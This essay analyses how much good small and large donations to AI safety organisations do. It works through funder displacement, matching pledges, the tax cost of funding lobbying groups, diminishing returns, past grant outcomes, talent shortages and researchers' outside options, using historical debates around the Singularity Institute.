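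People giving a few hundred or a few thousand dollars have fewer options than they did a year ago, because Longview Philanthropy's Emerging Challenges Fund is closing. The fund had granted more than $3.5 million since 2022. In 2025 it raised $1.5 million from 2,171 donors, an average of about $700 each, while Longview directed over $50 million in all, according to *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*. Longview designed the fund to support work that is easy to explain to the public. Such work is probably also easy to explain to Longview's wealthier clients, who might well have paid for some of the same grants.

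The Long-Term Future Fund has closed as well. Giving What We Can had relied on only these two funds in this area, according to its *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026). It approached eight possible replacements, and only one, a nuclear weapons fund, was ready for evaluation. From October 2026, some or all of the money small donors give to the Risks and Resilience Fund will therefore wait until Giving What We Can finishes more evaluations in early 2027.

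The Transformative AI Fund, which replaced the Long-Term Future Fund, is open to donors of any size and typically makes grants below $150,000. Lundin (2026) writes in *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* that whether a new project can run a pilot often depends on a first grant of $25,000, and that many large funders don't make grants that small. If so, donations to the fund should displace little money from other donors. But one reason the old fund's managers gave for leaving was that other grantmakers now run large programmes for some of the same applicants, such as people changing careers. Displacement is probably higher for those applicants than for someone starting an unusual new organisation.

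Lundin also warns that donors who choose for themselves tend to find the most visible organisations, which are often the ones that least need more money. This argument comes from someone raising money for a fund, but it is plausible because well-known groups are visible to large funders too.

### When a matching campaign adds money

In a donation match, a large funder promises to give more when other donors give, rather than less, as happens with displacement. How much the match adds depends on what the funder would otherwise have done with the money.

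In 2010, Michael Anissimov announced the *Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge* for the Singularity Institute, an early example of donation matching in this field. Jaan Tallinn and Edwin Evans, the head of a mobile software company, promised to match every gift to the institute dollar for dollar until 20 January 2011, up to a total of $125,000.

Anissimov didn't say what would happen to any money left unclaimed. At one point the institute was still more than $31,000 short of its goal. A $1,000 gift at that point brought the institute $2,000 if Tallinn and Evans would otherwise have kept the unclaimed money, but only $1,000 if they would have given it anyway.

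It seems more likely that Evans and Tallinn would have given the money anyway. Evans was a long-time donor, and Tallinn said in the announcement that the importance of the institute's work "cannot be overestimated". Someone who believes that has little reason to withhold $31,000 because other people gave too little. Tallinn has also kept funding the same organisation, now called MIRI, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

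The challenge may also have raised money by giving people an occasion to donate. Donors announced their gifts in the comments, and others praised them and donated too. One gave $2,700, the whole balance of a bank account, and later added $850. Another sent $13,200. But some of this money would have come anyway. One donor, who had made an annual gift a few days before the challenge, responded by making the 2011 gift early, during the matching period. That gift counted towards the $125,000 but may have added nothing to the donor's total over the two years.

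Another commenter argued against timing gifts to matches, reasoning that the matching donor wants the match to succeed, so supporters of the cause gain nothing by gaming it. This is right if the matching donor will pay the full amount regardless. But if the payment depends on other people's gifts, and those gifts often fall short of the full match, waiting to give until there is a match does bring the organisation more money.

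The Survival and Flourishing Fund's matching pledges are more credible because it distributes the money only if outside donors meet the conditions. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists about $9.7 million in such pledges, 28% of everything the fund recommended that year. FAR.AI could receive up to $919,000, of which $719,000 was a matching pledge. One aim of the matching programme was to make organisations less dependent on the fund.

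Even a real match doesn't double the good a donor's dollar does, because Tallinn can give an unclaimed dollar to another organisation. When *r* is 1, a donated dollar is worth 2*v* − *w*, which is just *v* if the other organisation is equally good. A match is most valuable when the donor thinks the organisation is much better than whatever the matching donor would otherwise fund.

The pledges also make it easy for two donors to take credit for the same money. Applicants who agreed to receive part of their funding as a match scored higher, because the software counted the outside donations they would have to attract. If Tallinn and an outside donor each give a dollar and each take credit for both, they will believe they have added four dollars between them when the organisation has received two.

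Matching funds can also run out. In MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, outside gifts exceeded the fund's match by about $200,000. Someone who gave $10,000 therefore brought in no matching money, because the other donors would have claimed the whole match. Nobody could have known this in early December. A donor who thought at the time that there was a 40% chance the match would go unfilled should have expected a $10,000 gift to bring in about $4,000 in matching money.

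### The case for funding politics instead of research

If large funders already pay for research, donors may do better to support work those funders avoid. An advocate of political giving took this argument furthest in 2026, urging donors to stop giving to research organisations and fund lobbying instead.

The argument depends on US tax law. Gifts to a 501(c)(3) charity are tax-deductible, but the charity can do only limited lobbying and can't support or oppose candidates. A 501(c)(4) organisation can lobby without limit, but gifts to it aren't deductible. Individuals can give cash directly to a 501(c)(4), while private foundations can do so only under burdensome rules, and most donor-advised funds (accounts that hold money a donor has already set aside for charity) don't give to 501(c)(4)s at all.

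FAR.AI raised more than $30 million from several funders, and MATS received nearly $40 million from Coefficient Giving. By comparison, the Center for AI Safety's Action Fund, a 501(c)(4), spent $310,000 on lobbying in 2025, and the AI industry spent over $100 million lobbying the federal government.

These figures show that research receives much more money, but they are weaker evidence about the effect of the next dollar. The MATS grant is nearly twice the total cash gifts that MATS lists for 2025, so it probably covers several years. The Action Fund had more than the $310,000 available, since the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $772,000 for it that year. The comparison with industry is between one group's lobbying and that of hundreds of companies.

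Political groups also have large donors. Coefficient Giving gave $3 million to Americans for Responsible Innovation, a 501(c)(4), in August 2024, and Anthropic gave $20 million to another advocacy group. ControlAI, which campaigns for an international ban on superintelligence, accepts only gifts of at least $100,000. A donation to these groups is therefore likely to displace some money from other donors, though probably less than a donation to FAR.AI or MATS would.

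Other donors are least likely to replace a missing donation where the law caps what each person can give, as it does for US election campaigns. A billionaire who has reached the limit can't make up for a missing small donation, and foundations can't contribute at all.

Giving up the tax deduction has a price. Take a donor with an income of $5 million who gives $1 million in cash to a 501(c)(3):

- The first 0.5% of income, or $25,000, earns no deduction under the rules that began in 2026.
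- The other $975,000 is deductible at 35%, which saves $341,250 in federal tax.
- The gift therefore costs the donor $658,750.

For the same personal cost, the donor could give $658,750 to a 501(c)(4). The charity would have received 1.52 times as much, so the political group must do at least 1.52 times as much good per dollar to be the better choice. State taxes can raise this figure, and the calculation changes for a donor who gives shares. For smaller gifts, the tax disadvantage of giving to the political group can disappear. An engineer who earns $3 million and gives $15,000 gets no federal deduction for a gift to either organisation, because the whole gift falls within the first 0.5% of income.

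Michael Dickens, who publishes detailed reviews of where to donate, agreed with much of this but replied that the distinction between research and advocacy matters more than tax status. Several 501(c)(3) charities do advocacy, including MIRI, Palisade Research and PauseAI US. Dickens thinks all of them except perhaps MIRI are short of money, because most large funders dislike advocacy whatever its tax status. The writer he was answering accepted that his distinction was more important, but defended the tax categories as a guide to who else is able to pay.

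Dickens's reply seems right. If PauseAI US is as short of money as a 501(c)(4) is, a $1 million gift to it costs the donor $658,750 after the deduction. The 501(c)(4) is then worth choosing only if lobbying and campaigning do over 50% more good per dollar than the advocacy a charity is allowed to do. That is possible, but low displacement doesn't show it, because both groups would have that advantage. Dickens also doubted that advocacy would still be short of money a year later.

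### Where new donors have an advantage

Coefficient Giving makes a broader case for new donors, which applies even if they keep funding research. In October 2025, it wrote that the grants it could recommend to outside funders were typically two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal spending on AI safety.

If Good Ventures would otherwise have made the whole gift itself, each dollar a donor gives is worth one dollar of Good Ventures' marginal spending. A dollar given to something Good Ventures won't fund would be worth two to five. A donor who chooses the first when the second is available therefore loses between half and four fifths of the possible value. Giving up the tax deduction to fund a political group is justified at a multiple of 1.52, so a group that really was in the two-to-five range would justify it.

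Good Ventures declines some grants that Coefficient Giving's staff consider outstanding, such as support for certain conservative groups working on AI policy. The source of the money can also change what it achieves. A right-of-centre group in Washington is more persuasive with recognisably right-of-centre donors, and a group working on European policy benefits from European ones. Money from Good Ventures may be a poor substitute for money from those donors.

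An older estimate supports this. *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety right now*, a forum post from late 2024, guessed that groups outside the largest funder's scope could reach only about a quarter of the available money, and estimated that they faced a funding bar 1.5 to 3 times as high in that year's Survival and Flourishing Fund round. For example, Coefficient Giving stopped funding the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, and in 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $777,000 for it. A small donation to the think tank may no longer replace money from Coefficient Giving, but it could replace money from Tallinn.

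There are reasons to discount the two-to-five figure. Coefficient Giving was trying to recruit donors, and it offered its advice to people giving at least $250,000 a year, who can fund things that smaller donors never hear about. If the figure credits donors with the full value of matching money, it is too high, because that money would have done good elsewhere. The figure also predates the large increase in funding. Coefficient Giving noted that climate philanthropy had received about 20 times as much as AI safety, but at the 2026 level of AI safety funding the ratio would be between five and eight if climate giving hasn't changed. More money from other funders may have closed some of the gaps. But Good Ventures' marginal grant may have become less valuable as its spending has grown, which would raise the two-to-five figure.

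A donor without $250,000 can still look for organisations that could use more money than a large funder gave them. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) recommends funding beyond what Tallinn gave, so that other donors can provide it. Such a list goes out of date quickly, but it is better evidence that an organisation needs money than the organisation's own statement.

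New donors can also correct a dominant funder's mistakes. Coefficient Giving admitted that it had been slow to see that advances in AI were making technical safety work more valuable, and was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, a smaller fund with many donors, had already been paying for some of it. Those grants displaced almost no other funding at the time, because Coefficient Giving hadn't yet decided to make them. New donors can correct such mistakes only if they choose differently from Coefficient Giving and judge well when they do.

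Independence from a single funder also benefits the organisation, which could otherwise lose all its funding through one decision. How much a single gift helps depends on the organisation's size. Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures supplied nearly all of MATS's cash gifts in 2025, and another $100,000 from someone else would have lowered their share by less than half a percentage point. If a group with a $400,000 annual budget lost its only funder, the same $100,000 would keep it running for three months while it looked for another.

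## Whether more money produces more useful research

A gift that displaces no other donor's money can still add little research if the organisation has no good use for it. An organisation's room for more funding is the amount it could use well on top of what it already expects to receive. Even an excellent organisation may have little room, in which case *u*, the usefulness of marginal spending relative to average spending, is low.

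### How a good organisation runs out of good uses for money

Suppose a hypothetical organisation has two managers who supervise four researchers each. Each of the ten people costs $250,000 a year, so eight researcher-years cost $2.5 million, or $312,500 per researcher-year. A donor offers another $250,000, which would buy 0.8 researcher-years at that average cost. But the managers have no time to supervise anyone else, so a ninth researcher would work unsupervised and get half as much done as the others. The gift therefore buys the equivalent of 0.5 researcher-years, and *u* is 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or about 0.6.

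With $1.25 million, the organisation could hire a third manager and four more researchers, and *u* would be 1. This works only if a suitable manager exists and wants the job. Otherwise the organisation has to save the money or accept weaker hires.

Funders can run short of good projects as well as people. The Long-Term Future Fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like* (2023) shows how quickly this can happen. The fund's managers scored each application from −5 to 5 and funded those above a threshold. They ranked six months of applications by score, added up the costs from the highest score down, and wrote fictional but representative examples of the grants the fund would add at each level of income.

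| Money for six months | Threshold | A grant the fund would add at this level |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | – | $55,000 for a highly recommended computer science PhD to study how advanced models fail |
| $1 million | – | $120,000 for a machine learning PhD to develop a new way of interpreting models |
| $5 million | 2.5 | $75,000 for a gifted master's graduate to work with a senior researcher |
| $7.5 million | 2.0 | $85,000 for a computer science PhD whose earlier grant had produced no substantial results |
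| $10 million | below 2.0 | $2,000 for a student to present a paper that the managers didn't think mattered much |

The fund had about $1 million in reserves and firm promises at the time, so a new donation would have paid for grants like the $75,000 one. A donor who expected to pay for the $55,000 grant would have been too optimistic, because the fund was going to make that grant anyway.

The ranking is rough, since the managers scored applications carefully only when they fell close to the threshold. The lower rows may also be too pessimistic because they assume that applications would not improve, whereas the managers said that with $10 million they might look for better projects or save some of the money. In 2024, the Long-Term Future Fund's *The Grant Decision Boundary* reported that extra donations would fund projects of "similar or slightly lower quality" to those the fund had narrowly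 accepted or rejected. *u* seems to fall gradually for a fund that makes many small grants, but an organisation that needs one particular manager can suddenly reach the limit of what it can usefully spend.

### What the Singularity Institute would have done with more money

In February 2011, Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell asked Jasen Murray, the head of the Singularity Institute's fellows programme, and several others about the institute's room for more funding. They put its costs at about $500,000 a year and its income over the previous year at $500,000 to $700,000, including $250,000 from Peter Thiel.

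Eliezer Yudkowsky earned about $80,000, the president Michael Vassar $60,000, the chief operating officer Amy Willey $50,000, and the researcher Anna Salamon $36,000. The fellows programme cost $15,000 a month, mostly for room, board and small stipends. Together, these salaries and the programme made up about four fifths of the budget.

Karnofsky asked whether substantially more money would lead to substantially more work. The institute had no immediate plans for the extra money. It was considering better living and working space, and wanted a small surplus in case it found someone worth hiring. Vassar also hoped to assemble a panel of experts to make sense of the research on subjects such as nutrition, though perhaps as a separate organisation. A project to build a safe AI could one day cost several million dollars a year, but the institute was still doing preliminary work and didn't yet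 have the team.

An extra $100,000 in early 2011 would probably have bought little AI research that year. It might have allowed a good hire later, but a donor who divided the gift by the cost of a researcher would have greatly overestimated its effect.

The institute wasn't seeking GiveWell's recommendation to new donors, so Karnofsky asked what to tell existing ones. In stock-market terms, he said, "hold" would mean current donors should keep giving but new ones shouldn't start, and "sell" would mean nobody should give. He reached no verdict in the conversation. He agreed that AI could threaten humanity's survival, but he saw little evidence that this team could prevent that, and he wanted achievements that outsiders would recognise, such as patents or commercial products. The institute was trying to publish more in academic journals, but it was warier of commercial AI work, which might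 help others build dangerous systems.

Some of the institute's staff later complained that Murray was the wrong person to ask. But Karnofsky had asked Vassar for someone appropriate, Vassar had suggested Murray, and both Vassar and Willey had corrected the notes before GiveWell published them. The institute later published a strategic plan and a list of projects for donors to support. A supporter pointed out that the first project on the list, the Singularity Summit, would go ahead without another donation.

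### Karnofsky's case for withholding donations

Karnofsky was more critical in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), posted on Less Wrong, a forum that many of the institute's supporters used. By then, he was advising even donors who cared most about existential risk to keep their money for now.

He thought the institute had achieved too little and had set itself no clear targets beyond things like a new website or more papers. It also hadn't explained the 2009 theft to his satisfaction. He warned that people tend to overestimate a new project's chances because they compare it with organisations they have heard of, which are mostly the successful ones, and this applies to any donor.

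Karnofsky also counted the lack of outside endorsement against the institute. Supporters had pointed to Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, but Karnofsky found no public statement in which either man endorsed the institute's particular views, and their talks suggested to him that they disagreed with it. Thiel might have been giving because he liked the conference or wanted to encourage ambitious technology in general. Small donors may therefore be wrong to treat a large gift as a sign that an expert has checked the research.

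Karnofsky also thought the institute might be making the danger worse, mainly because it wanted to build AI that acts on its own goals rather than "tool" AI that only gives advice. He considered tool AI much safer, but Yudkowsky disagreed. If Karnofsky was right, the institute's work did more harm than good, and more funding would have increased the harm.

Some supporters answered that the institute deserved money even if it had almost no chance of success, because the stakes were so high. If a catastrophe would prevent 10<sup>16</sup> future lives, a one-in-a-trillion chance of averting it is worth as much as saving 10,000 lives. Karnofsky called this a form of "Pascal's Mugging", after a thought experiment in which a mugger gets a wallet by promising an unimaginably large reward. He argued that such a flimsy estimate should barely shift a donor's prior expectation that a project will do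 about as much good as others.

Carl Shulman, a researcher at the institute, objected that Karnofsky's example expectations gave almost no chance to results far above the ordinary, so someone who held them would have dismissed the eradication of smallpox in advance. Karnofsky replied that he was asking for strong evidence for extraordinary claims, not rejecting them outright.

Shulman also argued that if the future is astronomically valuable, so is anything that slightly improves humanity's chances of survival, possibly including vaccination. This weakens the supporters' argument, because a donor can't use the high stakes to choose between organisations. The institute didn't rely on that argument, and its leaders maintained that their chance of having a large effect wasn't tiny.

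After reading a draft, Luke Muehlhauser, who had recently become the institute's executive director, told Karnofsky that the complaints were generally either correct, especially about past competence, or ones the institute hadn't clearly answered in writing. In a longer reply he admitted that its arguments were often vague, that it hadn't tried very hard to get impressive endorsements, and that its leaders had often overestimated their own rationality. By then the institute had won court judgments against two former employees for the stolen money and recovered several thousand dollars.

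Muehlhauser still thought donors should give to the institute. He explained that the institute had spent most of its time winning supporters because a serious research team needed a few million dollars a year and some exceptional mathematicians, and until very recently it had no prospect of getting either. He also thought that reforming the institute would be easier than starting a new organisation. Karnofsky had suggested that donors put their money in a donor-advised fund set aside for existential risk, but Muehlhauser pointed out that the charity running such a fund doesn't have to follow the donor's wishes.

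The disagreement most relevant to donors was in the comments. One supporter argued that the institute could not have made its recent improvements if everyone had waited to see them before giving. Another reader replied that the improvements came several years after the extra money, and that this looked less like the result of a plan than of idle funds attracting both thieves and talented people. This reader asked whether the institute lacked resources or competence.

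In early 2011, the institute was probably limited by a lack of competence, or at least of people and plans, rather than money, since its income covered its costs and nobody had a use ready for more. The main constraint is less clear for 2012, when the institute had new leaders and specific projects. Karnofsky's advice also has a drawback when everyone follows it, because better management takes money and few donors are excited to pay for it.

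### How much of a gift becomes the research a donor wants

A 2011 Less Wrong post, *Safety culture and the marginal effect of a dollar*, tried to estimate the effect of one more dollar. It assumed that 100 good papers on AI safety would persuade 30% of AI researchers to take the subject seriously, and that each paper would cost $100,000, the full cost of a graduate student for a year. It credited each paper with one hundredth of the effect, on the grounds that the field was "very far from the realm of diminishing returns".

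This assumes that an additional paper would be as useful as the average one. A commenter asked what an eleventh paper could add after ten had already warned that AI was dangerous. Another suggested narrower technical subjects, such as whether a system's goals would stay stable. That seems like a good answer, and researchers have since found plenty to write about, but the institute may still have been unable to find people to write those papers in 2011.

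Another comment gives some evidence that it couldn't. The institute had planned a series of papers and badly underestimated how hard it would be to get skilled people to make progress on them. A conference accepted one paper, but the organisers then cancelled the event. An outside author took on a paper about philanthropy and AI risk but never delivered it, and the person who took it over hadn't finished it either. Many of the papers eventually appeared in some form, so delay was a bigger problem than outright failure.

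The same discussion turned to the Future of Humanity Institute, Nick Bostrom's centre at Oxford. When someone remarked that it also converted funds into research papers, another reader asked, "Converts funds, or converts marginal funds?" Shulman answered that extra money would pay for more researchers, at about $200,000 for a two-year position. They would not be as productive as Bostrom, so he suggested that donors look at the last several hires instead.

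Shulman estimated that one in every two or three hires did the kind of work a donor worried about existential risk would want, while some did essentially none of it. A year of relevant research would then cost $200,000 to $300,000 on average, rather than the $100,000 a donor would expect from the price of the post alone. The share of useful researchers might rise over time, because Shulman thought they were more likely to stay.

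A member of the Oxford institute replied that its past record was misleading. The institute had done less relevant work because it lacked unrestricted donations and had to apply for academic grants with other aims. A private gift, the member said, would let its researchers work on what they, and probably the donor, considered most important. If so, the marginal dollar was more useful than the average one, and *u* was above 1. The claim came from the organisation that would receive the money, but it is plausible for any research group that relies on restricted grants. Such a group still has to find able researchers who are interested in the right questions, and the member acknowledged that each hire was a gamble.

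### What became of past grants

In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021), Nuño Sempere checked what had happened to grants the fund had made at least two years earlier, in November 2018 and April 2019. He reviewed 23 grants totalling $803,650 and left out five more because of possible conflicts of interest. He worked mostly alone, searching briefly for each grantee on Google and two online forums.

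| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Sempere described this as a success rate of 30 to 40%. The true figure could be much higher. Grants that met or exceeded expectations received 41% of the money, but the share would be 76% if all the grants about which very little was known also succeeded. Sempere followed up on some of the grantees who had left little trace online and found that they had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

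The categories also measure success against expectations, which may have been modest. A $50,000 grant to a community centre in Moscow counted as successful because the centre survived and kept running events. A $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, counted as better than expected because his average views rose from about 20,000 to 107,000. Sempere noted that the videos' value depended on whether they produced researchers, donors or some wider change, which he couldn't measure. A donor can't learn much about the return on research from either grant.

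His most useful finding is that applicants who had already done the kind of work they proposed were significantly more successful. If a fund supports those people first, the next dollar goes to someone less experienced, and the past success rate overstates what that dollar will achieve.

Public evaluations are still scarce. Sempere kept his notes on most grantees private to avoid harming people who had taken reasonable risks. One of the fund's managers later wrote that the fund had commissioned some evaluations but was unhappy with the results. According to Lundin, the fund had made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million by the time it closed, so Sempere's sample covers less than 3% of them.

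Lundin expects most early grants to return little or nothing, and a few very large successes to justify the rest. For example, Coefficient Giving gave $250,000 in 2019 to a student summer programme with no permanent staff, and the programme became MATS. If one grant in 50 is that successful, a random sample of 23 grants has a 63% chance of containing none. A small sample can therefore contain many disappointments even when the portfolio is very good, and it can't show that the portfolio is good either.

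MATS reports that 80% of those who took part before 2025 went on to work on AI safety, and that 10% founded an organisation in the field. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of recent evidence on hiring, warns that less prestigious programmes may do worse. The MATS figures also measure careers, and someone can work in the field for years without producing useful research.

### What limits the field in 2026

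The shortage of people has changed since 2011. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete research fellowships in 2026, and many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Organisations still struggle to hire, mainly because they have too few experienced people to supervise new ones.

In 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, MATS Research found that each senior researcher can guide only a few juniors before the quality of the work suffers, even when there is money for more. Organisations therefore look for people who need almost no supervision, and they rely heavily on recommendations from colleagues they trust. The interviews don't measure how large the shortage of supervision is, and few of them covered policy work. But the finding is more credible coming from MATS, which trains junior researchers, because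 it suggests that training more of them won't be enough.

AI tools may be making the shortage worse. Some interviewees said that experienced engineers notice when AI-written code is badly designed, while juniors often accept it and leave others to rewrite it. Within two to five years, organisations expect to need fewer juniors for routine technical work and more people who can choose good research questions. A gift that pays for another junior post may therefore have a lower *u* than it would have had in 2023.

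Money might do more if it paid for a research manager or a head of operations. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* argues that one good head of operations could allow an organisation to hire several more researchers. But these posts are among the hardest to fill, because experienced managers seldom know the field and people who know the field are usually junior. A donor could ask whether the organisation has a candidate in mind. If the organisation has been searching for a year with the salary already in its budget, another donation probably won't help.

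There is less agreement about whether the field lacks founders. Lundin believes that it has too few new organisations to absorb the incoming money, and that small early grants would persuade more people to start one. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports no solid evidence of a shortage of founders, and raises the possibility that there may be enough of them but too little support. Small grants could help in either case, but they would help more if Lundin is right that the cost of trying deters people.

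Funders are short of staff too. Muehlhauser, who now works at Coefficient Giving, wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that a new grantmaker there would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. By one estimate, only 30 to 60 people in the world investigate AI-safety grants full-time. A commenter doubted that this was too few, calculating that the field had about 28 people per grantmaker. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that the field was probably larger than the commenter assumed, and that the relevant number was how many more people could join if someone found and funded them.

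The blogger Scott Alexander, who has evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, raised a harder objection. He named five organisations, including METR and MATS, that he thought could each use another $10 million well, and asked why the money was sitting idle. Without discussing particular groups, Muehlhauser gave four reasons why an organisation that Coefficient Giving considers good might still be short of money:

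- It wants more of its money to come from other funders.
- It could do some good with more money, but not enough to meet Coefficient Giving's standard.
- It has found new uses for money since its last grant, and Coefficient Giving can't reinvestigate every organisation every few months.
- It is waiting for a review that nobody has time to do.

Only the second reason implies that the next dollar would do less good than usual. In the other three cases, an outside donor may have found room for more funding, though it perhaps won't last long. For example, METR's fundraising this year may already have closed the funding gap that Alexander saw in May. A donor can ask the organisation which of these reasons applies, when its largest funder last reviewed it, and what it has received since.

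## What funded researchers would do without the money

A salary adds research only if the researcher would otherwise have done less of it. The outside option, meaning whatever the person would do if the donor-funded post did not exist, therefore determines *a*, the last factor in the formula for added researcher-years. Let *H* be the hours a gift pays for, *h* the hours the researcher would have spent on relevant work anyway, and *q* the value of one of those hours relative to a funded hour. Then

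**a = 1 − (q × h ÷ H)**

The table applies this to a full-time post of 2,000 hours a year. The values of *h* and *q* are invented.

| Outside option | *h* | *q* | *a* |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same research, unpaid, in spare hours | 600 | 1 | 0.70 |
| A university post | 1,000 | 0.8 | 0.60 |
| Safety work at a frontier lab | 2,000 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Work that makes AI more capable | 2,000 | −0.1 | 1.10 |
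| An unrelated paid job | 0 | – | 1.00 |

A donation adds least when the researcher would otherwise have done safety work at a lab, because a company would have paid for similar work. If the researcher would otherwise have done capabilities work, meaning work that makes AI more capable, the donation adds more than the hours it funds because it also prevents some harm.

A donor rarely knows which row applies but can average the rows' values of *a*, weighted by probability. If a researcher has a 40% chance of carrying on in the evenings, a 30% chance of joining a lab's safety team and a 30% chance of taking an unrelated job, *a* is about 0.66.

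### The 2010 dispute over day jobs

In 2010, readers of Less Wrong argued about whether the Singularity Institute needed to pay researchers. A commenter called cousin_it saw no need for the institute, arguing that Eliezer Yudkowsky would have had just as much impact if he had kept a day job and published his ideas online. cousin_it pointed out that Einstein had done physics while working as a patent clerk, and asked readers to imagine that he had instead supported himself through a "Relativity Foundation" that spent ten years advertising a forthcoming theory without publishing any rigorous results.

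Einstein is a poor guide to what most researchers would do without funding, even though he published special relativity while working at the patent office. We don't hear about the clerks whose physics went nowhere because they had no time for it, and Einstein himself left for a university post in 1909. Another commenter, RobinZ, replied that setting up a foundation is harder than being a patent clerk. That is true, but most of the researchers whom donors fund don't have a foundation to run.

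Yudkowsky answered, "I cannot work two jobs and do justice to either of them." He said that he lacked the time, mental energy and focus, and asked whether anyone would expect nuclear engineers or lawyers to do their work in their spare time. Donors paid his salary, so he had an interest in giving this answer, but he also knew better than anyone how he worked. The comparison with lawyers is less convincing, because people do plenty of demanding work part-time, only more slowly.

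cousin_it replied that a day job need not be exhausting, and gave a personal example: a programming job that required one visit to the office a week. During the month of the argument, cousin_it wrote two long posts for the forum and helped launch a website that mapped forest fires in Russia, which drew 40,000 visitors a day for a while. Vladimir Nesov, another regular, objected that it takes luck or ingenuity to find a job like that. This seems right, and it matters for donors. A researcher with such a job needs a salary much less than one whose job takes 50 hours a week.

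Nesov also argued that difficult problems require thousands of hours of background study before anyone can ask the right questions. Suppose a problem takes 5,000 hours to learn. Someone who studies it for 600 hours a year without funding needs more than eight years, while a full-time researcher needs two and a half. If the research has to be finished before advanced AI arrives, the slower researcher may contribute nothing, and the 600 hours a year shouldn't be subtracted from the donation's value.

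Wei Dai, who did relevant research without pay, asked how one person working part-time could match an institute that hoped eventually to support at least ten full-time researchers. cousin_it thought the hard part was finding ten capable and motivated people, and that such people, for example Wei Dai, would keep working even without the institute.

Wei Dai rejected the example. He was pursuing philosophical questions that interested him and happened to be relevant to safe AI. If he had wanted to build a safe AI, he said, he would have wanted secure funding, a full-time team and a building. He added that most people have several interests, and that money and status can shift those interests, perhaps without their noticing. Research on safe AI had to compete with other fields for a small pool of very capable people.

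Paying the most devoted researchers adds the least research time, because they would carry on without the money. Funding makes more difference to able people who would be almost as happy working on something else. It also affects what people study, since unpaid researchers follow their own curiosity and have no reason to choose the topic a donor considers most urgent.

cousin_it had a further objection, which was that nobody yet knew how to attack the problem. "You can't build a 747 before some hobbyist invents the first flyer," as cousin_it put it, and money was not what limited mathematical breakthroughs. Wei Dai agreed that the field wasn't ready for an engineering project. But he thought the institute could pay for theory in the meantime, and that it would be useful to have an organisation in place if someone made an unexpected breakthrough. That is a reason to fund an institute even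 when *a* is low, although its value depends on how likely the breakthrough is.

### What universities reward

The commenter cousin_it preferred that researchers work at a university, as Nick Bostrom and the economist Robin Hanson did, with a day job as the second choice. Another commenter pointed out that Bostrom had founded his own institute at Oxford, mostly with donations, and that Hanson had spent many years on fairly standard topics to get tenure. Hanson had therefore given up some of his most productive years.

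The same commenter said that universities reward some of the topics that matter for existential risk and neglect others. Philosophers accepted Bostrom's work on anthropic reasoning, which concerns what people can infer from their own existence, but his work on superintelligence was a very poor career move. Economists did not take Hanson's papers on machine intelligence seriously. In the small field of machine ethics, work on military drones helped a career more than work on human extinction did.

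If this was right, the university row of the table needs a different *a* for each topic. A philosopher who wanted to study anthropic reasoning could do it at a university, so a donor who paid for it added little. Someone who wanted to study superintelligence would have had to spend most of their hours on something else until they had tenure, so a donor who freed them to work on it in 2010 was probably adding most of a researcher-year.

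The gap between the two kinds of topic has since narrowed. MATS reports that its fellows have co-authored more than 150 papers with over 7,400 citations, and FAR.AI publishes at the leading machine learning conferences. Young academics can now build careers on at least some AI-safety topics. Researchers with good proposals can also apply for doctoral and postdoctoral funding from public agencies in several European countries. *a* is therefore probably lower than it was in 2010 for technical work that conferences tend to accept, but it may have changed much less for unfashionable theory or for research that would embarrass a university's corporate partners.

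Academics don't always stay at universities. *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad for the Future of Science* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) cites a model based on nearly seven million papers, in which highly cited AI researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry the following year than ten-year veterans with average citations. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of youth from that of citations. But young, highly cited researchers are the ones a safety organisation would most like to hire, and a donor should probably assume that many of them are choosing between a nonprofit and a company.

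### What an evening hour is worth

Suppose a gift pays someone for 2,000 hours of research a year, and without it the same person would do 600 hours in the evenings. The gift adds 1,400 hours, so *a*, the share of the funded work that the gift adds, is 0.7. If an evening hour is worth half as much as a funded hour, the 600 hours count as 300. The gift then adds the equivalent of 1,700 funded hours, and *a* rises to 0.85.

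Evening hours are probably worth less, because the person is tired and has to work out again every night where they left off. *Best career models for doing research?*, a Less Wrong post, adds that people who do research on their own find it harder to network and to keep themselves working, have to get around journal paywalls, and may face bias from journals.

Evening hours may also be worth more than funded hours. Someone with only 600 hours will presumably spend them on their best idea, whereas a full-time researcher also spends time on meetings and their third-best idea. If each evening hour is worth 1.5 funded hours, the gift adds the equivalent of 1,100 funded hours and *a* is 0.55. The halved value seems more realistic for research that needs large experiments or colleagues, and the higher value for mathematics that one person can do with a notebook.

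Some researchers would still do part of the work without funding. One former MATS fellow thought about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, in their spare time while working as a postdoc on an unrelated subject. The Long-Term Future Fund awarded Gabriel Mukobi $40,680 towards a master's degree at Stanford, according to Zhang, Parikh and colleagues in the fund's payout report for May 2023 to March 2024. Mukobi reported that the grant replaced part-time jobs, which left more time for research and study. Mukobi finished the degree in March instead of June.

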